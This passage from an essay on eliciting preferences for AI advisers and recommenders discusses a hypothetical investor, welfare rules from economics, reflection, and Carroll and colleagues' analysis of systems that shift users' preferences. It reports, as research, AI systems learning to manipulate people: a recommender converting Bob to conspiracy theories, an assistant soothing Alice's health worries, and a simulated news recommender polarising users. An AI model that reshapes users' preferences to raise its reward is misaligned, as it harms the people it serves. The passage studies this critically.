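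Their main objection is that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a reasoner with consistent preferences trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Their example is Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner who shares Joe's feelings but has perfect knowledge, intelligence and self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he'd enjoy the cake, but that knowledge may not determine how to trade health against pleasure. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. If rationality required him to rank the two, he might have to invent a ranking, and it would be odd to call that Joe's hidden preference.

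*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without an inner reasoner. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. This avoids the psychological objection but doesn't help much with Ruth, because her preferences would fit together equally well whether she always preferred A or always preferred B.

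The adviser should therefore correct her only when it can identify a specific false belief. For example, if she thought "lost money" meant the fund had closed, the adviser should explain the term and ask again.

### Keeping the rankings that hold under every wording

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) relies on people's choices instead of guessing at their hidden preferences. It defines an ancillary condition as a feature of the choice that may affect behaviour but shouldn't affect how an adviser judges the result. Option x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. Where the person's choices conflict, the adviser has to accept the ambiguity.

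For Ruth, this rules out fund C and leaves A and B unranked. The adviser can show her both, but if it has to buy one without asking again, it needs another basis for choosing. In the earlier portfolio calculation, putting too much of a cautious client's money in shares cost about twice as much as the opposite error. That is a reason to buy B under uncertainty, but it doesn't show that Ruth prefers B.

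The rankings that survive cannot form a cycle. Suppose x unambiguously beats y, y unambiguously beats z, and z unambiguously beats x. Offered all three, the person couldn't choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. This contradicts the assumption that she always chooses something. The adviser can therefore always find at least one option in a finite list that no other option beats.

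The method depends on deciding what counts as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether the feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A red car is still red if a planner picks it, so colour is a feature of the car. Similarly, the purpose of Ruth's savings affects what owning the fund is like, whoever buys it. The wording of the questionnaire affects only how she chooses, so the adviser can treat it as ancillary.

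Designers can also exclude choices made under conditions that confuse or manipulate people. If a comprehension check showed that Ruth had misread the page about losses, the adviser could drop that choice, and A would then beat B. Other exclusions are more controversial because the choices themselves don't show which one to trust. If someone plans on Monday to save money but spends it on Friday, one economist may trust the plan because it was made away from temptation. Another may trust the spending because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is near.

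The word "never" is also too strict for real data. If Ruth picks A over C 95% of the time, she has a 64% chance of picking C at least once in 20 questions, which would make the ranking ambiguous. A practical rule would require her to pick A most of the time under every acceptable wording. The company must still decide which wordings are acceptable, because each wording it adds can only remove rankings.

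### Widening the options without ranking them

Robert Sugden rejects the idea that an economist should work out what is best for people and advise a planner to provide it. Collins explains in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which asks what arrangements people could each agree to. In Sugden's view, people benefit from having more opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent.

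An adviser following Sugden would offer Ruth all three funds at fair prices, describe them honestly and let her switch cheaply. It wouldn't call A or B her true preference, and it would have no reason to remove C, since leaving C on the list takes nothing away from her.

This approach suits a marketplace better than a personalised adviser. Ruth may have signed up because she doesn't want to compare 3,000 funds, and any list has to put something at the top. Sugden could reply that she should have the opportunity to ask for a recommendation, but the adviser would then need another method to decide what to recommend.

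### Following what she endorses on reflection

The statistician Leonard Savage held two preferences that together violate expected utility theory, which he was defending as a guide to rational choice. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000.

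Savage then imagined deciding each gamble by drawing one of 100 numbered tickets. In each pair of gambles, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks. For tickets 1 to 11, the choice is the same in both pairs, between $500,000 on all eleven tickets and $2.5 million on ten of them but nothing on the other. He decided that his second choice had been an error and switched to the 11% chance of $500,000.

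Savage reached an answer he could defend by reflecting, but the ticket table he used was another way of describing the gambles. He could have restored consistency by changing his first choice instead, and someone who rejected his theory might have kept both choices. Savage found his conclusion authoritative because he accepted the principle behind it.

The adviser could tell Ruth about both funds' good and bad years together and ask which choice she would stand by, then ask again on another day with the order reversed. If she settles on B both times, the adviser should buy B. If her answer changes with the order again, reflection hasn't produced a preference the adviser can rely on.

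### When serving a preference changes it

Reflection helps less if the system can influence what a person endorses. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She could have agreed in advance how to cancel the rule, perhaps with a day's delay.

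The problem is worse if developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's later satisfaction. It may learn that soothing her worries about health achieves this better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats badly but feels content, an outcome that would have horrified her when she gave the original instruction.

Carroll and colleagues represent such cases with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in a state *s* and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which includes her tastes, beliefs and moods. The system takes an action *a*, after which both states may change with probability

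T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, which scores any step, including steps taken while the person is in a different state. For example, Bob's current reward function would score a system showing him conspiracy theories later, when he believes them.

| | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's score in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
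| Bob's score as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories, he will be a conspiracy theorist in the next round, whatever his current state. If it does nothing, he will be in his natural state. In his natural state, Bob never wants to see this material, even if he comes to believe it, but as a conspiracy theorist he always wants to see it, so no single policy is best by both sets of preferences.

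A designer might try to maximise Bob's satisfaction as it occurs, measured by the sum of the scores he gives in each round. Over H rounds, doing nothing gets a total of 10 × H. Always showing him conspiracy theories gets −100 in the first round and 100 in each later one, for a total of −100 + 100 × (H − 1).

| Rounds | Never showing conspiracy theories | Always showing them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
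| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three rounds onwards, the best policy is to convert Bob. A stronger initial objection only delays this. If he scored the first exposure at −1,000, converting him would still be the best policy from the thirteenth round. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over a long period have a similar objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

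The system could instead keep using Bob's initial scores. If he starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer measures his preferences, the system will always show him conspiracy theories, and if he later changes his mind by chance, the system will try to change it back. Measuring his preferences again may not help, because by then the system may have led him to repeat his earlier answer.

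Serving a person's initial preference can also cause them to lose it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, so his assistant encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still uses his original preference scores.

### Eight objectives and their costs

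Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the two above.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Result for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Always shows conspiracy theories | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Always shows them | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Depends on his starting state | Can lock in an early preference |
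| Natural shifts | The person as she would have developed without the system | Does nothing | Can still make Derek a miserable poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence on how her preferences develop | Does nothing | Rules out helpful influence, such as teaching |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Keeps him in his current state | Favours clickbait, whose costs come later |
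| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer selects | Depends on the version | Requires the designer to decide which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person she could become | Does nothing | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD considers only policies that every version of the person finds at least as good as having no system. Among these, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, it relies on agreement, but between versions of a person rather than between wordings. Over ten rounds, Bob in his natural state scores constant conspiracy theories at −1,000 and doing nothing at 100, so he would veto them. An investment adviser following the rule could lower Ruth's fees, which every version of her would welcome, but couldn't move her savings into shares if any version she might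 become would object.

The eight objectives fail for related reasons. If the score comes from a person the system can change, changing her may be the easiest way to raise it. If the score comes from a fixed version of her, the system may override everything she learns later. If every version of her has a veto, the system can rarely act.

Carroll and colleagues give a strong argument that no formula can solve this using payoffs alone. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes beforehand and approves of once she has more energy. The payoffs are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but wouldn't want the recommender to convert Bob, and a rule that uses only the payoffs can't distinguish the two cases.

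The examples are deliberately simple, and Carroll and colleagues chose the scores themselves. Adding Bob's scores across time also assumes that 100 points means the same to him before and after his conversion, which nobody knows how to check. These limits matter for predicting what real systems will do, but the examples still count against the objectives, because a single plausible case can show that a rule can go wrong.

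### Evidence that recommenders change preferences

Simulations show that a recommender can learn to change its users if they respond as the researchers assume. In 2022, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues used interaction histories to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would shift simulated users' tastes. A recommender that maximised long-term engagement had an incentive to make tastes easier to satisfy. Penalising it for shifts beyond those expected without its influence reduced manipulation, and users still engaged. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans simulated a political news recommender, which learned to polarise users early because this made its later recommendations more likely to succeed. Both simulations assumed that recommendations can change people, so neither shows how much they do in real life.

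A large field experiment shows why this is hard to measure. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For about a week in 2022, the platform promoted videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users, and stopped doing so for each user once one of the videos had appeared. The researchers compared 100,000 users from that group with 100,000 from the rest. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second.

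Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues think the reminders revealed an existing taste for celebrity videos. The recommender had rarely shown such videos to some users, so it had little chance to learn that they liked them. Once those users responded to the reminders, it showed them more celebrity content.

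On this explanation, the users' behaviour changed because the feed changed, and their preferences may have stayed the same. Suppose a user's feed used to offer 50 celebrity videos a week, of which she watched 10, and now offers 100, of which she watches 20. Her viewing has doubled, but she still watches one in five. The campaign could also have created a new taste or habit, and longer viewing alone doesn't rule that out. A direct test would be to give both groups the same feed later. If the group that had seen the reminders still chose more celebrity videos, the users themselves had probably changed.

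Luo and colleagues say the updated feed better matches users' preferences, but late-night viewing, like clicks, may reflect temptation. The platform could ask a random sample of users at noon whether they were glad they had stayed up.

Experiments that ask people about their views have had mixed results. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for a group of Facebook users and also found no measurable effect on attitudes. But Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered feeds on X for ten days in 2024 to increase or reduce hostile political content, which changed people's feelings towards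 the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

The null results are evidence against large, rapid changes in political attitudes. They are weaker evidence about tastes in videos or investments, where people may have less settled views. Changing people's feeds for a few months also can't show how years with the original feed have affected them. A company that wants to know whether its system changes preferences should keep a random group of users on a simple, fixed feed and ask everyone the same questions over several years.

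### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences from values and reasons, so developers should treat a preference as evidence of what matters to someone and not as the final target. If Ruth prefers fund B because she needs a house deposit in two years, the adviser should serve that purpose and stop buying B once she has bought the house.

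They also argue that developers misdescribe the data they collect. A worker who compares two chatbot answers is usually judging which is more helpful or less harmful, and may not want either for herself. Her choice helps a developer learn a standard of helpfulness. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) also discusses this criticism. The confusion may be common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 research papers and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

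Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single preference score can work for a narrow task, such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to trade quality against price. For a general assistant, they would replace preference satisfaction with a standard suited to its role. By that standard, a good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice, and lets a person's values develop without manipulating them. It also refuses to help that person harm others.

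A less radical change would be to serve the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. This works when she changes her mind because she has learned something. But it gives no way to choose between her old and new preferences when both are well informed, as they might be after she becomes a parent or changes career.

A role-based standard gives Ruth's adviser clearer instructions in some cases. If she needs the money in two years, an adviser following a reasonable standard for financial advice would keep most of it out of shares, whichever wording of the question she had answered. If both A and B suit her circumstances, the adviser should explain the difference and let her decide. It shouldn't try to make her enjoy risk so that she is easier to satisfy.

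But the standard also depends on people's judgements, which can change with how they are asked. People might accept a rule that an adviser should "protect clients from losses" but reject one that would "keep clients out of rising markets", even if both describe the same policy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that developers would learn standards from human judgements and that everyone affected should negotiate them, but accept that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences. Their proposal therefore moves part of the elicitation problem from Ruth to the people who write the rules.

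That move has practical advantages. Few customers would answer hundreds of questions about their savings, whereas a regulator can spend months on one standard, test several wordings, consult hundreds of people and publish its reasons. But averaging those people's answers wouldn't remove a wording effect that they all share.

It also matters who controls the standard. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang, 2025) defends AI advisers that help people become who they aspire to be, in reply to Matthieu Queloz's warning that powerful companies could use such advisers to manipulate their users. Lang says his design would rule out interference by third parties if companies followed it. But a company that earns higher fees on share funds has a reason to decide that a good adviser encourages clients to be bolder, so somebody without that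 interest should write the standard and check whether the company follows it.
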